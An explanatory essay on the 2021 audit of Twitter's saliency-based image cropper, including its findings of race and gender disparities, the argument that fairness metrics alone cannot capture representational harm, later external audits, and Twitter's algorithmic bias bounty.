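# How Kyra Yee's Audit of Twitter's Image Cropping Was Received in Algorithmic Auditing

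## What the cropping audit tested, found and recommended

An algorithm audit systematically tests how an algorithm behaves, usually to find unequal or harmful treatment of people. It can be an external audit, done by people outside the company, or a self-audit, done by the company itself. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra reported a self-audit of the software that chose which part of a photograph to show in previews on Twitter (now X). They found that the software kept women in the preview more often than men, and white people more often than Black people. They recommended that Twitter stop using it, and argued that numerical comparisons like these could not capture the main harm.

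"Yee's audit" is shorthand for the work of three people, whom the paper lists as equal contributors. Yee and Tantipongpipat belonged to Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, or META, which is unrelated to the company Meta. Mishra came from a research group that worked on models for tweet content.

### How the cropper worked

Twitter cropped photographs to give previews a consistent size and fit more tweets on a screen. Its earlier software centred the preview on the most prominent face it found, or on the middle of the picture if it found none. Twitter announced a replacement in January 2018 in an engineering post, *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*, which listed the old method's faults: many pictures contain no face, and the detector missed some faces and reported others that did not exist.

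The new cropper relied on saliency, a model's prediction of how likely people are to look at each part of an image. Researchers who track people's eyes as they view pictures find that people tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast. A neural network can learn from these recordings to score the regions of a new picture. The best networks were too slow for a service that received millions of images a day, so Twitter's engineers trained a smaller one to imitate them and removed the parts that required a lot of computation but contributed little.

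For each upload, the network produced a map of saliency scores. The cropper centred a frame of the required shape on the highest-scoring point, shifting the frame if it would have run past the edge of the picture. Other cropping systems use the whole map, for instance by fitting in as many high-scoring points as they can. Relying on one point rarely mattered when the picture showed one person. But a wide preview of a tall picture with a face at each end has room for only one face, and the highest-scoring point determined which one appeared.

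### The complaints of September 2020

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, posted pictures of a Zoom call on Twitter to show that Zoom's virtual background failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed Madland and left the colleague out, and it did so again after he reversed the picture, as Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) recounts.

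The next day another user, Tony Arcieri, posted tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The previews showed McConnell. Users retweeted the post more than 76,000 times, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020). They also proposed other explanations, which Arcieri tested. Swapping a red tie for a blue one made no difference, but inverting the picture's colours did, an early hint that the contrast between light and dark mattered.

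Other users objected that previews of women centred on the chest or legs. Yee and colleagues took up both complaints and added a third concern, that people had no say in how the software cropped their pictures.

Some users pointed out at the time that a striking example cannot establish a pattern. Vinay Prabhu, a machine learning researcher, ran 92 trials using portraits with plain white backgrounds from the Chicago Face Database, and the cropper favoured Black faces over white ones. Twitter replied that it had tested the system before launch and found no racial or gender bias. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes that test. Engineers joined two faces in one image and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point, 200 times for each of four comparisons (white with Black, white with Indian, white with Asian, male with female). A sample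 of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a racial preference as large as the one the audit later measured, which was four points away from an even split.

### The design of the test

Yee and colleagues ran a larger version of the earlier test. They used photographs from WikiCeleb, a dataset of 4,073 pictures of people who have Wikipedia pages. They took each person's gender and ethnic group from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, and sorted the ethnic groups into the broader racial categories of the US census. After they dropped every subgroup with fewer than 100 pictures, four remained: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men.

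The four groups make six pairings. For each pairing, the researchers drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and ran the saliency model on the joined image. The group whose photograph contained the highest-scoring point counted as "favoured" in that draw. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times per pairing. The procedure isolates the choice between two people, but it is somewhat unrealistic. Two people standing close together in a real photograph may both fit inside the crop, so the results do not show how often real previews left somebody out.

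The audit tested for demographic parity, a fairness metric that is met when groups receive an outcome at equal rates. Here, that means the crop keeps each group equally often. If *p* is the share of draws in which the model favours group A over group B, then B's share is 1 − *p*, and parity means that both equal 0.5. The result can also be given as a ratio, the less favoured group's share divided by the more favoured group's, where 1 is parity and lower values mean greater disparity.

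### Differences by race and gender

The largest gap was between white women and Black men. The model's crop kept the white woman in 63.5% of draws and the Black man in 36.5%, a ratio of about 0.57.

Wired's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021) reports that the model favoured white women over white men 62% of the time (a ratio of about 0.61) and over Black women 57% of the time (about 0.75). It favoured white men over Black men only 52% of the time (about 0.92). The preference for women was stronger among white people than among Black people.

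Twitter's own summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), reports an 8% difference from parity in favour of women and a 4% difference in favour of white people. These figures are easy to misread because they are distances from 50%, so a 4% difference means a split of 54 to 46, or eight points between the groups. The BBC's *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI* repeated the racial figures as plain "differences".

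With 10,000 draws, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way, so even the small preference for white men is unlikely to be due to which pairs happened to be drawn. But this margin does not account for the choice of photographs. All the results for white women use the same 213 pictures, and a different 213 might have changed the figures by more than a point.

The audit also tried two variations of the test. Scaling every photograph to the same height changed little, which suggests that neither image size nor the black padding beside shorter pictures caused the differences. The second variation scored each photograph separately and then compared the highest score from each. The model still favoured women, but its preference for white faces shrank among women and reversed among men, so that it favoured Black men over white men. The racial disparity therefore depended partly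 on what else was in the frame and can't be summarized in a single number.

Yee and colleagues suggest that contrast explains the disparity. Most WikiCeleb photographs have dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, and dark eyes stand out more on a light face. Prabhu's white backgrounds would then have produced the opposite result. Women's heads also vary more in tone than men's, perhaps partly because of make-up, and the saliency scores in women's pictures varied more too. The researchers judged the backgrounds and eye colours by looking through the pictures, and they call these explanations suggestive rather than conclusive. They add that explaining the disparity by contrast would not excuse it.

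### Argmax bias

The cropper's final step is another part of the explanation. Suppose a picture contains two faces, and the model scores the left one 0.51 and the right one 0.49. A rule that always takes the maximum (the "argmax") selects the left face every time. If the cropper instead picked a face at random in proportion to the scores, the right face would appear 49% of the time. Yee and colleagues call this effect, in which a small difference in scores becomes a large difference in outcomes, argmax bias. If faces from the same group score slightly higher in picture after picture, that group gets nearly all the previews.

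Repetition makes the effect worse. Everyone who uploads the same picture gets the same crop, and a few popular pictures account for a large part of what people see. Viewers may come to connect an event with the one person shown in the preview. In the paper's example, a group picture of AI researchers, several faces score almost equally, but moving from the highest-scoring point to the second highest shifts the crop from the bottom of the picture to the top. The amplification follows from arithmetic, but its effect on what viewers believe is a theory that Yee and colleagues propose testing with user studies.

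### Crops away from the head

To test the complaint that crops focused on women's bodies, the researchers randomly selected 100 photographs of each gender from those that were at least 1.25 times as tall as wide and had more than one salient region. These conditions made a full-length figure more likely and meant the crop could centre on something other than the head. In each group of 100, at most three crops missed the head. Those crops centred on things like a badge or the number on a sports shirt, for men as well as for women. A sample of ten pictures per gender, with bare chests, low necklines or sleeveless tops, gave similar results.

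Yee and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and the results turned out to depend heavily on the choice of photographs. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later found body-centred crops in 138 of 336 red-carpet pictures of women in front of logo-covered backdrops.

### The recommendation and the alternatives

The researchers did not propose to retrain the model until its figures balanced. Even a perfectly balanced cropper, they argued, would leave a risk of representational harm, meaning harm done by how a group is depicted, because it would still decide for people how they appeared. They recommended that Twitter remove saliency-based cropping and, where possible, show pictures whole. They compared six approaches, including the existing one:

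| Approach | User's control | Risk when several points score highly | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the highest point (Twitter's model) | None | High | Argmax bias |
| Choose a point at random, weighted by score | None | Reduced | The same picture can produce different crops |
| Average the high-scoring points | None | Reduced | The crop may fall between two subjects |
| Offer the user several high-scoring points | Some | Greatly reduced | More work for the user, and no point may suit |
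| Let the user choose any point | Full | None | A decision for every picture |
| Show the whole picture, with padding if necessary | The picture appears as uploaded | None | Very tall or wide pictures become tiny |

Random choice and averaging address argmax bias, but the software still chooses the crop. The three approaches at the bottom of the table also address the lack of control. Yee and colleagues noted that approaches could be combined, for example in an automatic crop that the user must confirm when the top points lie far apart. They presented the comparison as a starting point and asked for studies with users, especially from marginalised groups. They also accepted that automatic cropping might suit services with smaller audiences and less sensitive material.

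### The limits that the researchers admitted

The labels were the most obvious weakness. Wikidata mainly covers celebrities from the United States and other Western countries, and the census categories reflected an American view of race too. Ancestry is also a poor guide to how someone looks in a photograph, since people of the same ancestry can look very different. The test left out people of other genders because the dataset contained too few of them. It also handled people of mixed race badly, because the researchers picked one ethnic group at random when Wikidata listed several for a person. They had hoped to use photographs labelled by skin tone from Gender Shades, an earlier study of commercial face-analysis software, but a licensing problem prevented it. Yee later said in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that the paper did a good job but was "pretty limited in scope", with race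 reduced to Black and white.

The researchers did not examine the training data either, so they could not tell whether the disparities began with the people whose eye movements the model had learned to predict. Tech Brew noted that the subjects of eye-tracking studies are often college students. If their attention favoured some faces, the model could have learned the same preference, and contrast would explain only part of the disparities.

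### The order of events

Accounts of the case often run its stages together. Tech Brew, for example, mentions the publication of the audit and the partial shutdown of the cropper in one breath, as if they were a single step. The sequence was as follows:

- **1 October 2020:** Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping, to let users see in advance how a picture would appear, and to share a further analysis of bias.
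- **10 March 2021:** Twitter began a trial with a small group of users of its iOS and Android apps. Single photographs in standard shapes appeared whole, and very wide or tall ones were subject to a simple crop around the centre, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter is Testing Full-Size Images in Feeds on iOS and Android* (2021).
- **5 May 2021:** Twitter extended the change to everyone who used the apps, but only for tweets with a single picture, as Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today* (2021) reported.
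- **19 May 2021:** Twitter announced the results of the audit and released the paper and its code. The paper appeared in a journal, the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, that October.
- **30 July to 6 August 2021:** Twitter held a bias bounty, a contest that paid outsiders for finding further harms in the same model. The dates come from Twitter's *algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021).

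The published audit cannot have caused the removal of cropping in the apps, which came two weeks earlier. Twitter had promised to change course even before that, a month before the researchers collected their photographs in November 2020. According to Wired, Dantley Davis, Twitter's chief design officer, had favoured showing whole pictures since the controversy began. The investigation took about four months, so its findings may have strengthened the case for doing so inside the company before they were published.

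After the change in May, Twitter still used the model on its website, for tweets with several pictures and for thumbnails. In September 2021, after the bounty had ended, a company spokeswoman told Tech Brew that decommissioning the algorithm was still "a work in progress".

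## The case against relying on fairness metrics alone

Yee and colleagues recommended removing the cropper for reasons that did not depend on the disparities they had measured. They objected to automatic cropping even if its rates were equal across groups, and they thought the same problem would arise wherever a system risks representational harm.

### The argument

Yee and her colleagues chose demographic parity because it addresses under-representation. When two people cannot both fit in the frame, no crop is ideal, but keeping each group in the frame at roughly equal rates at least means that neither is cropped out more often than the other.

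Yee and colleagues define representational harm as harm from a depiction that reinforces a group's subordinate position in society. They draw on a 2017 lecture by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's account of stereotyped images that keep Black women subordinate. The concept covers under-representation, but also stereotyping, denigration and failure to recognise someone's humanity. Researchers usually contrast it with allocative harm, where a system denies someone a job or a loan, but one can lead to the other. In one of the paper's examples, searches for names perceived as Black were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records, which can keep the person from getting a job.

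Yee and colleagues begin by arguing that the meaning of a crop depends on what the picture shows. They ask the reader to imagine a photograph of a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned person, first as software engineers and then as criminals. Appearing in the preview helps a person shown as an engineer and harms one shown as a criminal, yet a parity test scores both as favorable. Suppose a cropper always shows the white person in 100 pictures of engineers and always shows the Black person in 100 pictures of suspects. Each group appears in half of the previews, so the ratio is a perfect 1, even though every preview reproduces a racist stereotype.

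More visibility is also not always better. Commercial face-analysis software has been less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men, but facial recognition is also used to watch communities of colour. Yee and colleagues also cite Jennifer Nash, a scholar of Black feminism, who writes that images of Black women are common in pornography while Black female nudes are rare in the Western art canon. A metric that only measured how often Black women appear would not distinguish between these kinds of image.

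When a crop centres on the number on a woman's sports shirt, people scrolling past don't know that the number caused it. They see a woman's body without her head, against a long history of pictures that treat women as sexual objects (the "male gaze", in film theory). This can cause harm even if the software has learned nothing about women's bodies and crops men in the same way just as often.

Yee and colleagues also question the task itself, because asking whether crops are fairly distributed assumes that every picture has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, which a model can predict from records of eye movements. They compare the task to the philosopher Shannon Vallor's example of trying to optimise the colours of the perfect painting. Better predictions do not help if there is no correct answer to predict. They conclude that designers should ask what harm a system can do, not only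 whether it treats groups differently, and should leave the choice of crop to people.

### How well the argument holds

A defender of metrics can reply that it took a metric to establish a systematic disparity, which neither Twitter's earlier test nor the users' examples had done. Yee and colleagues accept this. They call parity a useful signal and claim only that it is insufficient on its own. But their case for removal would be just as strong if every pairing had come out at 50%, so the measurements did little to support that remedy, though they did resolve the users' complaint.

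Even the finding of unfairness depended on a judgement about how much disparity to tolerate, which the metric could not determine. Under the paper's formal definition, a group suffers disparate impact when its rate divided by the other group's rate is at most 1 − ε, where ε is the margin of tolerance. Black men's ratio against white men was about 0.92, which counts as disparate impact if ε is 0.05 but not if it is 0.1.

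The argument is weaker where it generalizes from one metric to all of them. Yee and colleagues tested demographic parity on pairs of portraits, then concluded that formal metrics in general cannot capture the harm. But context can in principle be measured. An auditor could detect the harm in the example of the engineers and suspects by labelling the pictures and computing a rate for each kind. Somebody would first have to think of the relevant contexts and decide which depictions degrade people, though, and no list would cover everything that people post on a social network. The defensible claim is the narrower one that a metric can check for a harm someone has already described but is unlikely to reveal one that nobody has thought of.

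Letting users choose the crop has gaps as well. The person who uploads a picture is often not the person in it. Yee and colleagues mention harm to both, but the alternatives they list give the choice to the uploader, who could deliberately crop out a colleague. They also cite Nash's warning that self-representation has limits because viewers bring racial assumptions to what they see. If users favored white faces when choosing crops, discovering this would require a count like the audit's. Showing the whole picture avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer it to a tool for choosing the focal point.

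The paper offers no direct evidence of how viewers or the people pictured experienced the crops. Its account of the harm comes from history, film theory and Black feminist thought. These sources are enough to show a risk, but not to show how often the harm occurred or how serious it was.

### An external audit of three companies

Vinay Prabhu, who had run the 92 trials in 2020, later worked with John Whaley and Abeba Birhane to audit Twitter's, Google's and Apple's croppers. They presented the audit at the computer vision conference WACV in 2022. They copied the format of the Obama and McConnell picture, a strip 583 pixels wide and 3,000 high with a face at each end and a white gap between them. The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers stated their own race and gender and posed under controlled conditions. They used only neutral expressions and made every face the same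 size. They built 500 strips for each of six pairings and recorded which face remained after cropping.

| Pairing | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women – Black men | 448–52 | 99–299 | 111–389 |
| White women – Black women | 409–91 | 180–209 | 104–396 |
| White women – white men | 351–149 | 119–287 | 183–317 |
| White men – Black men | 294–206 | 128–265 | 137–363 |
| Black women – Black men | 269–231 | 120–294 | 339–161 |
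| Black women – white men | 256–244 | 196–193 | 385–115 |

Google's figures do not add up to 500 because between 17% and 22% of its crops kept the white gap and lost both faces.

For Twitter, the bias runs in the same direction as in the company's own study, but the gaps are much larger. The cropper selected white women over Black men in about 90% of strips, against 63.5% of draws in Twitter's test, and over Black women in 82%, against about 57%. It selected white men over Black men in 59%, against 52%. The paper's text reports a strong bias against Black women when paired with white men, but the counts were 256 to 244. With 500 strips, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so that split is consistent with no preference.

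One plausible reason for the larger gaps is that the photographs were uniform. Celebrity pictures vary in lighting, pose and background, and sometimes the highest-scoring point is on a logo rather than the person. This variation pushes results towards an even split. For example, two groups' top scores might follow bell curves of equal width, with one group's average just high enough for it to win 63.5% of pairings. If the curves were half as wide with the same averages, that group would win about 75%. At a quarter of the width, it would win about 92%. Nobody has measured whether this happened, but the same slight preference could produce both sets of figures.

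Contrast with the background, which Yee and colleagues had suggested as a cause of the racial gap, cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, white surroundings should have favoured Black faces, but the new strips had a white gap between the faces and Twitter's model favoured white women more strongly than before. The other suggestion, that dark eyes stand out on a light face, could still be right. In a small sample that Yee and colleagues kept out of their main results, the model favoured Asian faces over white ones 60% of the time, which they tentatively attributed to darker eyes.

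The choice of pictures also cannot explain the differences between companies, since all three systems received the same strips. Apple's model selected Black men over white women by 389 to 111, nearly the reverse of Twitter's result, so the saliency models had no single bias in common.

### Body-centred crops

The two audits differ even more on how often crops centred on women's bodies. Prabhu and colleagues collected 336 full-length photographs of women from seven albums on Walt Disney Television's Flickr page. They labelled Twitter's crops by hand and found that 138 of them (41%) centred on the body. Yee and colleagues had found at most 3 in 100.

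Both teams give much the same explanation for the fault, which is that the model crops toward text and logos on or beside the body. Yee and colleagues drew their pictures at random from tall celebrity photographs, whereas Prabhu and colleagues chose red-carpet pictures because users had complained about crops of such pictures, and they required a backdrop covered in logos. Their 41% is therefore the rate under conditions likely to cause the fault. Even then, the rate varied from 19% for the 2016 Emmy awards to 79% for that year's ESPY sports awards. Neither team's figure measures how often the fault occurred on Twitter as a whole, which would have required a sample of real uploads. The red-carpet test also included no men, so it can't show that the fault affected women more.

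Comparison with Google's and Apple's models showed that the fault was avoidable. Google's crops included the whole face in all but three of the 336 pictures. Apple's model, which the researchers combined with Twitter's cropping rule to make the results comparable, included the face every time. This counts against the view that repairing the model was pointless, since a different model would have kept these women's faces in the crop. Yet the same Apple model selected Black women over white men by 385 to 115. Switching models would have fixed one problem and introduced another, and Prabhu and colleagues warn against treating either company's system as superior on this evidence.

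### Results that bend to the test

"Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms" warns about figures like its own. It found that small changes to the pictures, such as their aspect ratio, lighting or background shade, could radically change which group's faces survived the crop more often. This made it "worryingly easy to ethics-wash the survival ratios in any direction". A company that wanted to report parity could look for pictures that produced it. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, and presents its method, not its ratios, as the result.

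Yee and colleagues had argued that true parity would not be enough. Prabhu and colleagues add that there may be no true figure to find, only a figure for a particular set of pictures. Yee and colleagues had seen the same instability when the preference between Black and white men reversed in one version of their test, but they treated it as a clue to the cause and did not base their argument on it. The two objections are considerably stronger together, because a critic who rejects the cultural argument about representation still has to explain which test a company should have to pass.

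Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) ran a third test in *Beyond Skin Tone*, using Twitter's cropper on 22,500 pairs drawn from 739 faces in the Chicago database and its Indian extension, which covered five ethnic groups. Instead of relying on racial labels, they measured how light the skin was in each photograph and where its hue lay between red and yellow. They then rated the faces with the Elo system from chess, in which a win over a higher-rated opponent earns more points. The average ratings implied a 61% preference for light skin over dark and a 58% preference for redder skin over yellower, which a test of light and dark alone would have missed.

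This addresses a weakness that Yee and colleagues had admitted, since they had suggested skin tone as an alternative to racial categories. It does not remove the brittleness, because resizing a photograph still affected the crop. Thong and colleagues noticed this and kept each photograph's original proportions.

At least one result was stable, though. The cropping algorithm favored white women over all three other groups in both Twitter's study and the external audit, even though the two used different photographs, layouts and backgrounds. This agreement between deliberately different tests is better evidence than a precise figure from either one.

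### The argument in later research

Recent work has cited the audit more as a record of events than as an argument. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) mentions it in passing as the internal analysis that Twitter gave contestants to build on. Thong and colleagues cite it as evidence that cropping can be biased, but do not discuss its case against relying on metrics alone. They also credit it with finding body-centred crops, but the external audit found those, and Yee and colleagues reported nearly the opposite.

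Researchers have kept building metrics for representational harm, even though it is difficult to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating the ethics of AI systems, counted 104 such measures. The reviewers had to sort measures by the harm each source said it was studying, because similar comparisons between groups were used for several kinds of harm. In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026), representational harm appeared in 62 of 91 research papers. These counts are not evidence that the audit influenced this work.

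Some newer papers raise the same doubts as the audit about what such numbers mean. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) examined three widely used metrics for stereotypes in generated content and concluded that their validity can vary greatly with the population and the use. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) traces invalid measures to vague definitions and separates what a system does from its effect on the world. That distinction fits the shirt number well, because the audit counted where crops landed, while the possible harm lay in how viewers would interpret them.

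*Representation Fidelity* (2026) proposes auditing decisions about people against those people's own descriptions of themselves, and looks for harm to individuals whatever group they belong to. This suggests that self-representation, which Yee and colleagues contrasted with metrics, can itself be tested. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* objects that calls for more accurate depictions still leave Black people as the object of representation, and that none of the 28 media items it examined centred on technology led by Black people. By that standard, letting users choose a focal point gives them modest control, because somebody else designed the product.

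The papers whose arguments are closest to the audit's do not cite it. In one of them, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied software that labels images. They distinguish four harms to social groups: treating the group's boundaries as natural and fixed, stereotyping it, demeaning it and erasing it. They show that each of five types of measurement can apply to all four harms, so no single measure is definitive and one cannot tell from a measure which harm it is meant to detect. They also point out that remedies can conflict. Giving Black and white footballers the same distribution of labels might reduce stereotyping, but it could also deny that race shapes people's lives.

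Katzman and colleagues count denying someone the ability to identify themselves as a harm to that individual, which becomes a representational harm only when it forms a pattern affecting a group's standing. Yee and colleagues' audit is ambiguous because it does not separate the two when it describes the harm as users lacking the choice to represent themselves as they intend. A white man whose holiday photograph crops badly has lost some control, but he has not suffered representational harm under Katzman and colleagues' stricter definition. The argument for user control therefore applies to him even though the argument from subordination does not.

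Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, applied an earlier version of this scheme to software that writes one-sentence descriptions of pictures. They started from each harm and devised several measures for it, some of them deliberately broad, to flag where a closer look was needed. They concluded that "numbers never tell the full story" and warned against measuring only what is easy to measure. Yee and colleagues would agree with both points, but Wang and colleagues responded with more measures and possible repairs rather than a proposal to remove the software.

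The difference probably comes more from the products than from the principles. Twitter could show the whole picture with little loss, so an argument that the cropper was unnecessary could succeed without an agreed measure of its harm. Automatic captions can describe pictures to blind people who might otherwise get no description. When removing a system would also hurt people, someone has to weigh that loss against the harm the system does, and even imperfect measurements become much harder to give up.

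## Public self-audit or transparency on the company's terms

Companies that audit their own algorithms seldom publish what they find. Twitter published a result that contradicted its earlier assurance that the cropper was unbiased, released the code behind it, and ten weeks later offered outsiders money to look for further harms. Some writers on auditing consider this a model. Others think Twitter conceded little and set the terms on which outsiders could examine it.

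### The favourable case

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as how far independent assessors can check an AI system against ethical, legal and technical standards. They give Twitter as their first example of good auditability and contrast it mainly with COMPAS, software that scores the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. The maker of COMPAS kept the formula secret, so journalists had to infer the software's racial bias from its results. They add that good examples are hard to find because companies that discover a fault before launch usually fix it before the public hears of it.

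Outsiders made use of Twitter's openness. Prabhu and colleagues cite the released code in their external audit, which found much larger gaps than Twitter had reported. Thong and colleagues could still test the cropper in 2023, long after the apps had stopped using it for most single pictures. A company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to release code that others could use to produce worse figures.

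Twitter also compared well with its rivals. Tech Brew points out that in the months before the bounty, Google fired the leaders of its AI ethics team after their research on large language models (Google disputes that this was the reason), and Facebook shut down research on whether its News Feed polarised people. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* credits the company with doing public-interest work voluntarily. It also warns against overstating Twitter's bravery, since the results were unlikely to prompt a congressional investigation.

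The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation that campaigns against harmful AI, gave Twitter's bounty a qualified welcome. Its director of research and design, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told Tech Brew that the company had been "very thoughtful" about how it would judge entries. But Costanza-Chock called for much more than bounties: internal teams that check a system at every stage of development, external researchers, third-party auditors and significant regulation.

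### How the bounty worked

Rumman Chowdhury, director of the META team, had thought of a bias bounty three years earlier at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. Her team had about four weeks to prepare one for the 2021 conference. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay hackers to report security flaws, could enter. Entrants received the saliency model and the code that turned its highest-scoring point into a crop, and had a week to demonstrate a harm that went substantially beyond Yee and colleagues' findings. They had to submit any code and data needed to reproduce the result and propose a score for their own entry. They also had to explain the harm, why it mattered and how they had tested for it.

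Twitter's rubric first assigned points by type of harm. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more points than damage to someone's reputation, mental health or finances. Harms from ordinary pictures also earned more than harms that required a doctored picture. Denigration, for example, earned 20 points with an ordinary picture and 10 with a doctored one. The judges multiplied these points by factors for the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and the quality of the entry. The severity factor was highest when a harm fell disproportionately on several marginalised communities, or on people who belonged to more than one.

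Yee told Tech Brew that this was harder than judging a security contest because people disagree about what is harmful and what is fair, while a hacker either can break into a system or can't.

About 30 entries arrived, most in the last few hours. The META team had less than two days to grade them before passing them to four judges, one of whom, Peiter Zatko, was Twitter's head of security. First prize was $3,500, second $1,000 and third $500, and the most innovative and most generalisable entries won $1,000 each, for a total of $7,000.

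The winning entries covered much more than race and gender. They showed that the cropper rarely chose people in wheelchairs, favoured emojis with lighter skin, and preferred English text to Arabic script in memes. One winner, the company HALT AI, found that the cropper also cut out elderly people, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. The organisers added honourable mentions at the last minute for important findings that had scored too low to win, which suggests that the rubric left out some of what they valued.

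### The winning entry

Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at the Swiss technical university EPFL, won first prize by altering one face at a time and measuring how its score changed. Yee and colleagues had instead compared photographs of different people, who differed in many ways besides race and gender.

Kulynych used StyleGAN2-ADA, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. Changing the numbers slightly produces a slightly different face. He generated a face, recorded its highest saliency score, and then searched for changes that raised the score as much as possible while altering the numbers as little as possible. This produced 16 sets of six similar faces with different scores. As the scores rose, the faces often became younger, slimmer and more stereotypically feminine, with lighter or warmer and smoother skin.

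Kulynych's search did not require him to choose the groups in advance, so it could reveal a preference for slim faces, which a parity test of Black and white faces cannot reveal. Metrics tend to miss harms that nobody has thought of, and his method partly makes up for this.

Kulynych's evidence was weaker than the audit's, though. He alone judged how the faces had changed, and 16 sets can show a tendency but not how common it is. A face generator can also change several traits together, so it is hard to tell whether slimness or lighter skin raised the score. And a higher score affects a crop only if the crop could have focused on something else in the picture.

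Kulynych told The Next Web (2021) that his entry had "plenty of limitations", but he thought accepting suggestive findings could help people spot a harm early, instead of leaving the software in use for years while somebody gathered rigorous proof. This is a good argument for investigating weak evidence of harm, but not for treating the harm as established.

### How much Twitter opened up

In *Power and Resistance in the Twitter Bias Discourse*, Paola Lopez (2024) argues that Twitter could claim transparency without giving meaningful access. Entrants could submit a picture and get back a map of saliency scores, the highest score and the crops for several frame shapes. They could not see how the model had arrived at these results, a restriction Kulynych called a "significant challenge". Lopez considered this access more practical than what users had in 2020, when they posted pictures and looked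 at the previews, but no more meaningful.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* nevertheless classes the contest as "open box". The disagreement is mostly over definitions. The survey uses the Algorithmic Justice League's definition, which counts any substantial access beyond what the public already has as open, while Lopez is referring to access to the model's inner workings.

Still, Lopez underrates what entrants received. They could see the scores, while users saw only which face the crop kept, and Kulynych's search would have been impossible without those scores. Another entry, *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, used a modified version of the supplied code to look for bias by income, with pictures of things like front doors and toothbrushes. It covered 31 topics in the time available, which would have been impractical by posting pictures one at a time.

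Entrants lacked the means to explain what they found. Without access to a model's internals, a researcher has to try changes to a picture and see what happens, rather than calculate which one would raise the picture's score the most.

The training data was only partly open too. Yee and colleagues named three public datasets, two of viewers' eye movements and one of mouse movements. But Lopez notes, as do Prabhu and colleagues, that Twitter also mentioned unidentified third-party data in its 2018 engineering post. Outsiders could therefore show that the cropper preferred certain faces, but could not fully trace the preference to its source.

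Lopez's larger argument is that Twitter gained from its response to the criticism. She draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that resistance to power always arises within power relations. On her account, the users' complaints and the bias tests were resistance to Twitter's control over what people saw. Twitter could have fought back with an equally respectable test that found no bias. Instead, it accepted the criticism and then held a contest that presented it as fair and open. Lopez calls this "counter-resistance" and observes that such strategies can cost a company almost nothing.

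This theory explains why a company might welcome criticism, but it is difficult to test. If Twitter would have exercised power by disputing the findings and also did so by accepting them, neither response could count against the theory. The theory is more useful with criteria for a real concession. Lopez's specific complaints supply two, a model that outsiders could inspect and pay for those who did the work, and Twitter fell short on both.

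The contest also hurt Twitter's reputation. NBC News ran a headline saying that the company's "racist algorithm" was "also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic". According to Tech Brew, the idea came from a few employees, who had to win over the legal, security and marketing departments. Lopez acknowledges that her reliance on public statements makes Twitter look like a single actor. In Weizenbaum Institute's *Addressing the power struggles of combating algorithmic bias* (2023), she says that the ethics team "surely did their best" and that bias bounties might work well if participants were paid adequately. The employees' sincerity does not refute her argument, since a company can benefit from its staff's honest work.

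### Pay, scores and small groups

The Algorithmic Justice League examined the bounty more closely in January 2022, in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* by Kenway, François and colleagues. They studied what efforts to find algorithmic harms could learn from rewards for security flaws, using Twitter's contest as a case study. They thought the contest could have wide-reaching value, but *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* lists several of their objections.

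One criticism was that the people who first raised the problem got neither payment nor recognition. Chowdhury understood this, and told Tech Brew that when users find faults in a company's systems, the company is "essentially getting free labor". The users' complaints in 2020 came before the audit and prompted it, so they were not repeating a known finding. This weakens the best defence of the contest, which is that it paid for new findings, just as security bounties do not generally reward reports of a known flaw. Dividing a reward among everyone who had posted a test would have been difficult, but Twitter could easily have named Colin Madland and Tony Arcieri.

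Twitter's contest also paid for only the five best entries, leaving about 25 with nothing, whereas a typical security bounty pays for each valid new flaw. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, attributed the small sums to companies' incentives. Security flaws expose a company to financial losses and regulatory action, but the people harmed by a biased algorithm are usually not the company's paying customers, and regulators rarely enforce the rules on their behalf.

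Kenway and colleagues also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores. The rubric was public, but without scored examples nobody else could see how the judges had applied it, which made it harder for other organisations to adopt. There is no obvious defence of this, since Twitter could have published the winners' scores without embarrassing the losers by publishing theirs.

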